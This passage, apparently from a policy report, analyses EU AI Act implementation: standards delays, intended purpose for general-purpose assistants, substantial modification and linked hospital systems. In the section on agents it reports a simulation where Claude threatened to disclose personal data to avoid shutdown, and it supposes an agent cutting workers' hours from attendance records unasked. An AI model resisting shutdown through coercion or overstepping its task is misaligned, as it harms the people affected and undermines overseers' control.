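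Many existing systems will have longer to comply. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without assessment until it significantly changes the design. A firm could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it unassessed for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Tools built on language models change often, so they may not stay exempt for long, but the exemption gives their providers a reason to delay a redesign that would make the tool safer.

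Lawmakers postponed the duties partly because the standards were late. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and their deadline moved from April 2025 to August 2026, according to a document from the Council of the European Union. To speed up the work, the standards organizations CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on a standard that had received a positive response in consultation, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Comments would then have to wait for the next version, so companies may have to work with a standard that has known faults.

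CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard to appear, EN 18286 on quality management, in July. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for consultation in May 2026, as did the draft on cybersecurity. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the planned publication date for the cybersecurity standard.

Like any harmonized standard, EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity only once the Official Journal has listed it. The European Commission must first check it against the Act, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The standard covers the provider's organization, not the requirements for the AI system itself, so it cannot on its own give a biometrics firm or a lift manufacturer the option of self-assessment.

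Notified bodies are also late. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that designate and supervise these bodies, but *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found most states behind schedule a week before the deadline. Team-NB, which represents notified bodies for medical devices, warned before the July 2026 amendments that designation under the AI Act might begin only in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and then assess the devices.

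The amendments should speed this up by letting a body make a single application under the AI Act and product law, where the product law allows it. They also list codes for the kinds of AI each body is competent to assess, with separate codes for generative AI and for emerging technologies such as AI agents. But providers of biometric systems could still face a shortage of assessment bodies, because their duties start eight months before those for regulated products, and the temporary power to assess AI without a new designation covers only bodies that already work under product law.

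### Can product-safety law protect fundamental rights?

Critics have argued since the Commission's first draft that product-safety law suits physical hazards better than discrimination or unfair procedures. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights would write the detailed rules, and that most providers would then assess their own compliance. Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit argue in *The EU AI Act* that lawmakers put the protection of fundamental rights into a framework designed for product safety, and that the two fit together poorly.

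It is much harder to agree on a fairness test for a hiring tool than on a load test for a crane. Everyone wants a crane to stay up, and engineers can agree to test whether it holds 1.25 times its maximum load. In 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that several reasonable definitions of fairness generally conflict. If the share of applicants who would do well in a job differs between two groups, an imperfect tool cannot give scores that mean the same thing for both groups and also make errors that fall equally on both. Somebody has to decide which kind of unfairness to accept, but a committee of technical experts has no special authority to make that choice, and a company that assesses itself has a financial interest in it.

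Fair procedure is even harder to test in advance. Someone who loses a benefit is entitled to reasons and a chance to challenge them, no matter how accurate the software is on average. Whether the decision was lawful may depend on facts about that person that the provider never saw.

Defenders of the Act can reply that it doesn't replace laws on discrimination, privacy and public administration. An employer that discriminates can't use a CE mark as a defence. The product rules may even help claimants by creating evidence. Without test results by group and stored logs, a rejected candidate would find it very hard to show that a tool treats older applicants worse. Some discrimination also has a technical cause, such as a training set with few women in it, which a provider can find and fix like any other defect.

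In the final Act, lawmakers also responded to some of the early criticism by adding the fundamental rights impact assessment, a right to complain to a market surveillance authority, and a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI. They let the Commission write its own specifications if the standards don't adequately cover fundamental rights.

These replies are convincing about the value of the evidence, but less so about who examines it. A notified body must examine the AI that controls a lift's doors, while a company that sells a lie detector for questioning migrants at the border assesses its own product. The people most exposed to errors in a self-assessed system are poorly placed to complain. An equality body can obtain a provider's documentation through the market surveillance authority, but a rejected job candidate has no such access under the Act and, without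 other applicants' results, may have no reason to suspect discrimination.

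## Who decides what a general-purpose system is for

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants will have to put it through a conformity assessment, but one that sells a chat assistant may not have to, even if the assistant ranks applicants just as well. The difference is the system's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines as the use the provider intends for it, including the specific context and conditions of use. Authorities determine this from the provider's instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation.

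Most products have an undisputed purpose, but the vendor of a chat assistant may list hundreds of uses, or none in particular, and leave customers to find their own. In the AI Act, EU lawmakers made customers responsible for certification if they give such a system a new, high-risk purpose. In May 2026 the European Commission proposed a reading of the Act that would often leave that responsibility with the vendor.

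### Purpose, capability and use

Intended purpose is easy to confuse with what a product can do and with what people do with it. The maker of a tower crane sells it to lift goods, and that is its intended purpose. The crane is also strong enough to lift three workers in a skip, which is a capability. If a crew does this to save a long climb, that is an actual use. The maker can expect some crews to try it, so it is also reasonably foreseeable misuse and has to be considered in the risk assessment. But this misuse doesn't make the crane a hoist for people, which would be subject to stricter procedures.

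The AI Act has the same structure. The European Commission notes in its draft guidelines that foreseeable misuse is by definition outside a system's intended purpose. As the Act is worded, such misuse does not make a system high-risk.

Relying on the provider's intention makes sense because conformity assessment happens before the sale, when there is no actual use to examine. Capability would be a poor test for a general-purpose system, because a good language model can attempt most of the uses in Annex III. But providers can influence their own classification through how they describe the system's purpose. Lawmakers limited this by counting sales material as evidence, so a provider can't describe one purpose in the manual and advertise another.

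### Two rulings on medical devices

The definition closely resembles the one in medical device law, where the EU's Court of Justice has twice explained why the manufacturer's intention matters.

BioSemi, a Dutch company, sold ActiveTwo, a system that records electrical activity in the brain. A German competitor, Brain Products, sued to stop the sales because the system had no CE mark as a medical device. BioSemi replied that it did not intend the system for medical use. In *Brain Products* (case C-219/11), decided in November 2012, the court held that equipment for investigating a bodily process is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. The court reasoned that otherwise sports equipment that measures how an organ is working would need certification too.

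In the second dispute, Philips France and the trade association Snitem challenged France's requirement of a national certificate for software that helps doctors write prescriptions. The Philips software already carried the CE mark. In *Snitem and Philips France* (case C-329/16), decided in December 2017, the court held that a function is a medical device if it checks a patient's data for contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. But software does not become a device merely because people use it in a medical setting, and only the modules with a medical purpose need the CE mark.

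By the same reasoning, a chat assistant would not become a hiring tool merely because a personnel department has a licence for it. Separating the modules helps less with an assistant, since it has no hiring module that its vendor could certify separately. The court also didn't have to decide what happens when a manufacturer's disclaimer contradicts its advertising, or when a product has no particular purpose.

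### When a customer changes the purpose

Under Article 25(1)(c) of the AI Act, a customer can become a provider without touching the software. The rule covers anyone who modifies the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk, and lawmakers expressly included general-purpose systems. (A technical change to a system that someone has already assessed falls under a separate rule.)

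The customer then takes on all of a provider's duties for high-risk systems. If it uses the system itself, it is both provider and deployer. The original vendor is no longer the provider of that particular system, but it may have to help the new provider, depending partly on whether it had ruled out such uses.

This resembles the rule that treats a hospital as a manufacturer when it gives a device a new medical purpose. Both have the advantage that the organization choosing the risky use must produce the evidence for it. But such a rule works only if someone can tell what the original purpose was.

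### The Commission's draft on broadly marketed systems

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines would treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose, and the system as high-risk, if the vendor presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it or exclude those uses. This would apply in particular where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's examples or product positioning promote that use. The vendor has to describe the limits clearly, concretely and coherently in all its materials.

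Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, read this as making a general-purpose system high-risk by default unless its vendor explicitly excludes high-risk uses throughout. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) calls this effectively a presumption, and adds that many vendors advertise their assistants for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, so the exclusion may be hard to make credible.

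Under Paragraph 12 and Article 25(1)(c), which company has to certify a system for a given use depends on how the vendor describes the system in its manual and advertisements. Suppose an employer uses an AI assistant to rank job applicants. If the vendor already intended that use, the employer has not changed the system's intended purpose and remains a deployer, and the vendor should have carried out the assessment before the sale. If the vendor had properly excluded hiring, the employer becomes the provider and has to do the certifying.

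Article 25(1)(c) applies to systems that have "not been classified as high-risk", but it is unclear whose classification counts. If a vendor wrongly treated its assistant as ordinary software, the vendor and the company using the assistant could each argue that the other is the provider.

The draft is not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Even so, the compliance firm Secure Privacy expects market surveillance authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a company that departs from it would need to document its reasons. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, but none appears to have come out by early December. The Commission is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

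Borak (2026), in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, reported that business groups feared the draft would classify general-purpose AI as high-risk. BSA, a trade association for software companies, asked the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses. Its submission somewhat overstates the sentence's scope, because in the draft foreseeability matters only once a vendor has marketed a system broadly without consistent limits. But BSA has identified a real inconsistency. The sentence uses foreseeability to decide what the intended purpose is, even though the Commission explains two paragraphs earlier that foreseeable misuse lies outside the intended purpose.

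Other respondents were more concerned about the customer. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, the digital rights group CDT Europe wants the Commission to specify when deployers take on a provider's responsibilities by changing a system's purpose. The German chambers of commerce, DIHK, asked for a clearer division of responsibilities among the companies involved, with positive and negative examples for each sector.

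### Vendor or customer

DLA Piper's lawyers start from the view that users define the purpose of a general-purpose system because they determine what it does. This doesn't match Article 3(12), under which the provider's intention counts, but it fits Article 25(1)(c), which makes the customer the provider. The wording of Article 25(1)(c) is probably the best legal argument for leaving the duty with customers. Lawmakers chose to mention general-purpose systems there, and the mention would have little effect if nearly every widely marketed assistant were already high-risk.

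A vendor that wanted to certify an assistant for every listed use would have to test it on everything from marking exams to examining asylum claims. Most vendors would presumably exclude all the listed uses instead, so the duty would fall on customers anyway.

On the other side, the vendor knows the model, decides how to advertise it and earns money from its wide range of uses. Customers are often badly placed to certify anything. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a checklist for hiring systems built on another company's model. They found that the company building such a system is responsible for its final compliance but can struggle to get the technical information needed to prove it. A bakery chain with one part-time recruiter would have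 more difficulty than a bank. Gardhouse and colleagues also note that software companies in the United States have sometimes shifted risks onto users who had little practical control over them.

The Commission's position is strong when a vendor promotes a listed use. If a company advertises its assistant to recruiters but disclaims recruitment deep in its terms, Article 3(12) already counts the advertisement towards the system's intended purpose. The position is weaker when a vendor advertises a helpful assistant and never mentions hiring. Inferring that the vendor intends hiring use because it hasn't excluded it moves the test away from the provider's intention and towards what the system can do, whereas *Brain Products* supports a test based on intention.

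The draft may also require too little of vendors that do exclude high-risk uses, since they must word the exclusion consistently but need not block those uses technically. A vendor that rules out hiring in every document would apparently not be the provider of a high-risk system, even if it learned from its support desk that thousands of recruiters use the assistant anyway.

### A CV-ranking tool built on an assistant

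In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) identifies a basic difficulty with general-purpose systems. An authority can compare later uses of a hiring tool with the purpose recorded in its conformity assessment, but nobody has made such a record for a chat assistant. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, in a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, some of which have a commercial interest in who decides what these systems are for.

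In the easiest case, a company licenses an assistant and builds a recruiting tool around it. The tool sends the assistant a job description, a batch of CVs and a prompt template written by the company, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. Schnurr concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1)(c), because it has changed the assistant's purpose, even though the assistant is technically the same. The company is also the deployer when its recruiters use the tool.

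The company would probably be a provider even if paragraph 12 made the vendor responsible for the assistant. It has arguably developed its own system and put it into service under its own name, which is enough under the Act's general definition. It is less clear how much a company has to build before this reasoning applies. A saved prompt that every recruiter can open may contain the same instructions as the tool, but few people would call writing it software development.

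### Recruiters who drift into comparing candidates

In another of Schnurr's cases, a company licenses the assistant for all its employees. Management has never decided to use AI in hiring, and the personnel department still screens and ranks applicants by hand. But its staff use the assistant to summarize CVs and transcripts, and some have it compare candidates systematically by skills, experience and degrees.

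The vendor is the assistant's provider, and the company is its deployer. The company might also have become the provider of a high-risk system, but only if the staff's work counts as a listed use and the company has changed the assistant's purpose.

Whether using an assistant in hiring counts as a listed high-risk use depends on how much the assistant contributes. According to DLA Piper's explanation of the draft, the Commission asks whether a system "materially influences" a decision about a person, whatever its formal role. A tool that scores or ranks candidates, or writes individual evaluations that recruiters rely on, will typically be high-risk. A tool that puts CV data into a standard structure or finds duplicates can fall outside the high-risk category.

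Punzi and colleagues divide automated screening into stages. The software first extracts information from the CV and converts it into numbers, then scores the candidates and draws up a shortlist, and a person makes the final decision. The recruiters' request for a plain summary resembles the extraction stage, while their request to compare five candidates comes close to scoring. This distinction is unreliable, though, because a summary that omits a welder's welding certificate can end the application as surely as a low score would.

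It is even harder to decide whether the company has changed the purpose. The Act bases purpose on documents, and this company has written none. If a manager circulates a template for comparing candidates, that is evidence of a new purpose, but there is much less evidence if the manager knows what the staff are doing and ignores it. An employer that sets careful rules for using the assistant could therefore look more like a provider than one that sets none, which would discourage employers from setting rules. The Commission could reduce the problem by treating regular use that management tolerates as the company's own purpose.

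Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. A high threshold would leave applicants less protected. If the assistant is not high-risk and the company has not become a provider, the company has none of the deployer's duties for high-risk systems, such as telling applicants that it used AI. Paragraph 12 would close this gap if the vendor had marketed the assistant broadly. The vendor would have to certify the assistant for hiring, and the company would have the lighter duties of a deployer, such as assigning competent people to oversee it. A small employer could meet these duties much more realistically than a provider's.

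### A teacher preparing exam solutions

In Schnurr's paper, university teachers use the assistant to draft exam questions from their course materials and write sample solutions. They then mark the students' answers themselves, using those solutions as a guide. The vendor is again the provider and the university is the deployer. The university would become the provider of a high-risk system only if preparing the solutions counted as evaluating learning outcomes, a use listed in Annex III.

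The European Commission gives exam scoring as its example of a high-risk use in education. Here the assistant never sees a student's answer and produces no output about any individual, so the use probably stays outside the high-risk class. Schnurr considers the threshold unclear. There is some reason for doubt, because if the sample solution is wrong and the teacher doesn't notice, every student who answered correctly loses the same marks. CDT Europe wants the education category read more broadly and, according to CADE, cites the example of formative assessment, meaning tests that guide students during a course.

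If a teacher who is short of time pastes in students' answers and asks for marks, the assistant is evaluating students, but it is still unclear whether the university has changed the assistant's purpose or the teacher has misused it. A university rule against automated marking would support the university's claim of misuse, though less so if half the department ignored the rule.

### An agent that starts assessing staff

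Schnurr also considers a vendor that gives its assistant planning abilities and access to outside tools, so it can act with much less supervision. A company connects this agent to its internal systems. Suppose a warehouse manager asks it to plan next month's shifts at the lowest cost. The agent reads the attendance records and gives the fewest hours to workers it predicts will be late. Annex III covers systems that allocate work based on individual behaviour, but neither the vendor nor the manager chose that use.

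Agents sometimes use records in ways nobody requested. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2025 simulation in which Anthropic gave its model Claude a broad business goal and access to company emails. When Claude learned from the emails that managers planned to shut it down, it threatened to disclose personal information it had found there. Using attendance records to plan shifts is a much more ordinary step, and a manager might not notice it.

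The vendor is the agent's provider and the company using it is the deployer, but it is unclear whether anyone is the provider of a high-risk system. Article 25(1)(c) applies only if someone has modified the system's purpose. Schnurr thinks the provision is poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour, and wants the Commission to explain how responsibility should then be divided between the vendor and the company.

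Paragraph 12 might make the vendor responsible if it had marketed the agent for general use. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft also covers agentic systems that coordinate linked actions serving a high-risk purpose. Vendors usually avoid responsibility by excluding certain uses in the manual, but that makes little sense here because the exclusion only restricts what customers do, and this customer obeyed it. To make the exclusion effective, the vendor would have to build it into the agent, for example by preventing it from rating named employees.

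The company also made a choice when someone gave the agent access to personnel records. That decision leaves a record before any harm occurs, so an authority could reasonably treat it as evidence of what the company meant the agent to do. The evidence would often be weak, since a company may connect an agent to all its shared folders without checking what they contain. Gardhouse and colleagues note that it is unsettled whether authorities may look past a provider's stated purpose to how people actually use an agent. If they may not, a vendor that consistently excluded such uses and a manager who asked only for a cheap rota could both avoid responsibility for certifying the system that cut the workers' hours.

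## When a change turns a user into the provider

A retailer that buys a certified hiring system is a deployer, which has lighter duties than a provider. If it puts its own name on the system or changes the system substantially, it becomes the provider and is responsible for the whole system, including the parts it didn't change. Article 25(1) of the AI Act applies this rule to deployers, importers, distributors and any other third party. A company can also become a provider without making any technical change, by giving a system a new high-risk purpose.

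Relabelling is the simpler case. Under Article 25(1)(a) of the AI Act, a recruitment agency that sells a software firm's high-risk hiring tool under its own name becomes the tool's provider, much as a supermarket is legally the manufacturer of its own-brand kettles. The supermarket can't pass its responsibility to a subcontractor, but the Act lets the agency and the software firm allocate the obligations differently by contract. It is unclear whether such a contract binds the authorities or only determines which company bears the cost. It is also unclear how much branding makes a company the provider. A retailer that puts its logo on the page where applicants upload their CVs has arguably put its trademark on the system, though lawmakers were probably thinking of resellers.

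Under Article 25(1)(b), anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. According to Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, the original provider must then help the new one, including by supplying adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. An original provider that has ruled out high-risk uses need not help, but that exception makes little sense for a system that was already high-risk when it was sold.

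The new provider needs the help because Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after every substantial modification, even if only the company that changed the system uses it.

### What counts as a substantial modification

The definition in Article 3(23) has several conditions, including a change to the AI system itself. If a nearby factory closes and a hiring tool becomes less accurate because the applicants are suddenly much older, nobody has modified the tool, although the provider's monitoring should detect the problem.

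The change also has to come after the provider has sold the system or put it into service. This timing can be unclear, because software companies often test a new version by giving it to some existing customers. Schnurr points out that an authority could see such a test either as development of the next version or as use of a modified system. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 provides a separate procedure for real-world tests of high-risk systems, with a test plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved.

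The provider must also not have foreseen or planned the change in the initial conformity assessment. That assessment becomes the baseline for judging every later change. For most uses listed in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system, so it also writes its own baseline. The Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must describe a future change for it to count as foreseen. A provider could claim to have foreseen a change whether it wrote "We will retrain the model regularly" or a ten-page protocol with pass marks.

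Finally, the change must either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data, human oversight and accuracy, or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The word "affected" is vague, since an update that makes a tool better for most applicants may make it worse for a few. The best available benchmark is probably the accuracy the provider declared in the instructions, including any figures for particular groups.

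### Comparison with other product laws

Three other EU texts use the same concept, with differences that matter for someone who modifies a system only for their own use.

| Text | Which changes count | Effect of planning ahead | Does a change for the modifier's own use count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Those that affect compliance or alter the assessed purpose | Excludes changes foreseen or planned in the first conformity assessment | Yes |
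| Blue Guide | Those that alter performance, purpose or type, and also change the hazard or raise the risk | Excludes changes foreseen in the first risk assessment | Only where the product law covers putting into service |
| Machinery Regulation | Those that create a hazard or raise a risk, and so require certain new protective measures | Excludes changes the manufacturer foresaw or planned | Yes, for a business |
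| Cyber Resilience Act | Those that affect compliance with cybersecurity rules or alter the assessed purpose | Excludes risks the manufacturer has already assessed, in the Commission's reading | No, the modifier must also supply the product to others |

The new Machinery Regulation has the most concrete test. A factory that speeds up a press has substantially modified it if the higher speed creates a danger that calls for a new guard, and that guard requires changes to the safety controls. Engineers can usually tell whether a machine needs a new guard, but it is much harder to tell whether new training data has affected a hiring tool's compliance with a requirement that data be "sufficiently representative".

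The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, has the definition of "substantial modification" closest to the AI Act's. In draft guidance from March 2026, the European Commission applied it to several software updates. A messaging app that gains group chats is not substantially modified if the manufacturer assessed the risks of group chats at the start and took measures against them. A dashboard that only displayed data from machines is substantially modified if an update lets it control them. An application that gains a "remember me" button is also substantially modified if the manufacturer never considered that someone might steal the stored login. The classification depends on how the update affects risk, not on how much code it changes.

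The Commission also proposed that security updates should generally not count, because their main purpose is to reduce risk. The AI Act contains no similar rule for updates that correct a bias. One would be useful, because a vendor that discovers its tool underrates women returning from parental leave should know whether fixing the fault will require a new assessment.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announced the final version of the guidance in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the guidance confirms that the modifier becomes the manufacturer but need not repeat tests on aspects the modification leaves unchanged. If the change doesn't affect the security of the whole product, the modifier's obligations cover only the modified parts.

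The Blue Guide has the same rule on repeating tests, and it would presumably guide assessments under the AI Act. The rule helps less with AI than with machinery, because replacing a crane's hook leaves the engine as it was, while retraining a model can alter the parameters behind every score. The modifier could probably reuse the documents on logging and the user interface but would have to repeat most of the accuracy tests.

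MDCG 2020-3, a guide for medical device manufacturers, has a flowchart and examples of significant and non-significant software changes. Fixing a bug or a security hole is normally not significant, while adding a diagnostic function is. The guide applies only to manufacturers with certificates under the old device directives, who may keep selling those devices for a transitional period if they don't significantly change the design or purpose. A manufacturer that makes a significant change loses its transitional rights, but its customer doesn't become a manufacturer. Schnurr recommends using positive and negative examples in the same way for the AI Act. The guide's own examples may be most useful for the Act's transitional rule, under which older high-risk systems stay exempt until their design changes significantly.

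### Changes agreed in advance

Some AI systems continue to learn after the sale, so they would need constant reassessment if every change counted as a substantial modification. Article 43(4) therefore excludes changes that the provider determined at the initial conformity assessment and described in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires the provider to explain how the system will stay compliant as it changes. If the system drifts beyond the limits in that description, the exclusion no longer applies.

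Article 43(4) applies only to systems that continue to learn. Many products built on language models don't, because the model stays fixed until the vendor installs a new one. The vendor can still plan updates, but must rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in Article 3(23), without Article 43(4)'s clearer instructions on what to document.

US device law has a more developed procedure. Normally a manufacturer has to submit a significant change to FDA before releasing it. In December 2022 Congress expressly allowed FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission. FDA had already accepted such a plan in February 2020 for Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff capture ultrasound images of the heart.

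FDA's guidance for AI software, finalized in December 2024, recommends that a plan contain three parts. The first describes each planned modification. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, including the results the update must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the modifications, individually and together, and explains how the protocol controls those risks.

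Suppose a company sells software that marks possible nodules on lung scans. Its plan might allow two retrainings a year on images from new scanner models. The protocol could require the company to keep test images separate from training images, and to release an update only if the software still finds at least 92% of nodules overall and 90% on every scanner model. The company would have to tell hospitals what had changed and be able to restore the earlier version. If a retrained version found only 88% on one older scanner, the company could not release it under the plan. Teaching the software to detect heart disease would need a new submission, however good the test results were.

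Whether the pass marks in this example are strict enough depends on who approves them. The FDA can reject a plan whose pass marks are too lax. Under the AI Act, a notified body can do the same for a medical device, but the vendor of a hiring tool approves its own plan.

### The hiring system and its variants

Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a hiring system after it has passed its conformity assessment for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department later also uses the system to assess existing staff for promotion. The department gives it performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never used for training or validation, and adds a function that judges candidates from videos.

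Unless the vendor's assessment anticipated these changes, they are probably a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. The move to promotions would probably be enough by itself, because Annex III lists promotion decisions separately from recruitment. Schnurr thinks a shift from one listed use to another can be assumed to be substantial. If the video function inferred emotions from candidates' faces, the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work would probably apply, and no conformity assessment could make the function lawful.

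The retailer then has both a provider's duties for the whole modified system and a deployer's duties. Hiring a consultant to make the changes would probably not free it from the provider's duties. In its draft on the Cyber Resilience Act, the European Commission treats a company that "has the modification carried out" as the manufacturer. Article 25(1)(b) of the AI Act doesn't contain these words, but the Act's general definition of a provider includes a company that has a system developed for it.

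Schnurr then considers four smaller changes, and the answers become much less certain.

**More job roles.** The retailer keeps the system as it is but uses it for every vacancy, from warehouse staff to accountants. This stays within one listed use, recruitment, and Schnurr finds it unclear whether the change makes the retailer a provider. On a strict reading the purpose has changed, since Article 3(12) includes the specific context of use and the vendor assessed the system only for entry-level shop jobs. But the retailer has changed only the vacancies it applies the system to. If the instructions limit the system to entry-level jobs, the retailer can't lawfully carry on under either reading, because it is either a deployer breaching its duty to follow the instructions or a provider without an assessment.

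**Routine retraining.** Every so often, the personnel department retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications. The data is the same kind as before, but how well the tool performs for different demographic groups may change. If the vendor offered retraining as a feature, assessed it and set limits on the results, the retailer remains a deployer while it stays within those limits. If the vendor did none of this and the retraining affects compliance, the retailer becomes the provider. (Retraining a general-purpose model inside the tool can also make the retailer a provider of that model, under a separate test based on computing power.) The Act doesn't specify how large a change in performance between groups has to be to count. The retailer may not notice such a change, since its recruiters can see that the new shortlists resemble the old ones but not which good candidates are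 missing.

**New scoring weights.** The department changes how much each criterion counts and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings the vendor provided. The code and training data stay the same, but the risks may change. Raising the weight of an uninterrupted career from 5% to 30% would hurt people who took time off to care for children. Lowering the cut-off puts more people on the shortlist, which may leave recruiters less time to review each one. A vendor that supplies the controls must have expected customers to use them, but it may not have assessed every combination. The most sensible reading is that settings within the range the vendor tested are ordinary use. A vendor could make this much clearer by locking the settings it hasn't tested.

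**A replacement model.** The vendor swaps the general-purpose model inside the tool for a newer one, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. The vendor remains the provider and the retailer remains a deployer, even if the modification is substantial. The vendor needs a new assessment if it didn't plan for the replacement and the new model affects compliance. A plan that merely mentions "future models" should not be enough, because the vendor can't have assessed a model that didn't exist, though it could have set the tests that any replacement must pass. Hiring systems don't need a notified body, so the vendor decides whether the change is substantial and carries out any new assessment itself. The retailer's experience with the old version is now a poor guide to the new one.

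### Four certified systems in one hospital

In Schnurr's other main case, a hospital uses four high-risk systems from different vendors. Each has passed its own assessment and works acceptably alone.

System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before surgery. System B advises the anaesthetist on doses and is more cautious with patients whom A has rated high-risk. On the ward, System C monitors vital signs and raises an alarm if a patient gets worse. It sets looser alarm limits for patients whom A has rated low-risk, so that nurses don't face constant false alarms. System D uses C's estimates to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

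The provider of System A now recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The update follows a plan the provider declared in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But B and C may now receive scores outside the range on which their developers validated them.

Suppose the old version of A tended to overrate the risk for patients over 80 and placed many of them in the high-risk group. The new version correctly moves some of them down. C then gives these patients a looser alarm limit, which its developer chose for a low-risk group with few frail 80-year-olds. An elderly patient whose blood pressure is slowly falling might get help an hour later than before. With no warning from C, D might suggest moving the patient out of intensive care. The more accurate score has made the pathway less safe, even though C itself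 has not changed.

The law is fairly clear about each system separately. The provider of A needs no new assessment if it kept to its plan. Nobody has changed B, C or D, so on the wording of Article 3(23) nobody has substantially modified them. It is unclear whether the four linked systems together form another AI system, which would have its own provider and could itself be modified. The hospital is the obvious candidate for provider because it connected them, but it may have only switched on links in its records software.

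Other duties partly fill the gap. The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse includes misuse that results from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems", so the provider of A should have considered that other programs might use A's scores. Under Article 72, a provider must also monitor after the sale how its system interacts with other AI systems, where relevant. The hospital must make sure that the input data it controls suits each system's purpose, and it arguably controls the link that carries A's scores to C. It must also suspend C if it has reason to think that C has become dangerous.

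All of this depends on somebody noticing the connection. The provider of A may not know that C exists, and the provider of C may not know that A has changed. Only the hospital knows about all four, so it is the best placed to act, even though it understands the models least. If the vendors let it run the old and new versions of A side by side, it could compare them on last month's patients in a few days, counting how many patients change risk group and checking which of C's alarms would have come later. English hospitals already have to cover updates in their own safety cases, but many don't have a safety case.

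### How broadly to write the first assessment

Schnurr argues that because the first assessment is the baseline, providers can choose strategically how broadly to define it. If the hiring vendor's assessment covers all job roles, a range of scoring weights and regular retraining, customers can make these changes and remain deployers. If it covers only entry-level shop jobs with fixed settings, a customer that changes anything risks becoming the provider.

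A broad assessment lets the vendor, which knows the system best, test a range of settings once instead of leaving hundreds of customers to test their own. But a vendor that assesses its own product might list many future changes without testing them properly, and so avoid new assessments later. A cautious vendor might instead define the purpose so narrowly that most ordinary customers go beyond it. The Commission's approach to the messaging app would discourage the first tactic if it applied to AI, because a change would count as foreseen only if the vendor had assessed its risks and taken measures against them.

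Small updates can also add up. If a vendor releases twelve monthly updates that each lower the tool's accuracy for applicants over 50 by half a percentage point, the total loss after a year is six points. None looks substantial compared with the previous version. The correct comparison is with the initial conformity assessment, but the definition refers to "a change", so a vendor could argue that it only has to judge each update separately.

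Schnurr suggests periodically reassessing whether a series of minor updates adds up to a substantial modification, as a possible remedy. Routine updates could go ahead in the meantime. Schnurr also warns that the extra burden might outweigh the benefit, and that a very broad concept of substantial modification would discourage companies from improving their systems.

The cost would depend on the form of the check. A full conformity assessment every year would be hard on a small vendor and would largely defeat the purpose of letting routine updates through. A cheaper version would require the vendor to repeat its original accuracy tests each year, add some recent cases, and start a full assessment only if the results fell outside the limits it had declared. The vendor would still need people to collect and label new data. Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens to the decisions a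 tool made after an update took it over the limit but before the check revealed this.

The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on substantial modification among those the Commission plans to issue, but none appear to have come out by early December 2026. Schnurr wants them to cover changes to the model, to the system around it, to safeguards such as output filters, and to how human oversight is organized. Including oversight would stretch the definition of substantial modification, because a retailer that cuts its reviewing team from five recruiters to one has made its hiring process riskier, but it is hard to call that a change to the AI system.

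A periodic check would matter most for systems that no outside body has certified. A notified body's certificate lasts at most four or five years, and the provider needs a reassessment to extend it. The vendor of a self-assessed hiring tool has no certificate to renew, so it could release small updates for ten years without anyone outside the company comparing the current version with the one it originally assessed.

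## Duties on general-purpose models and on those who fine-tune them

The AI Act does not certify general-purpose models, so developers can release them in the EU without a conformity assessment, a CE mark or anyone's approval. Developers must still document their models, disclose some information about the training data and, for the most advanced models, test for large-scale risks and reduce them. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model, training it further on its own data, rarely takes on any of these duties.

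### What the developer has to do

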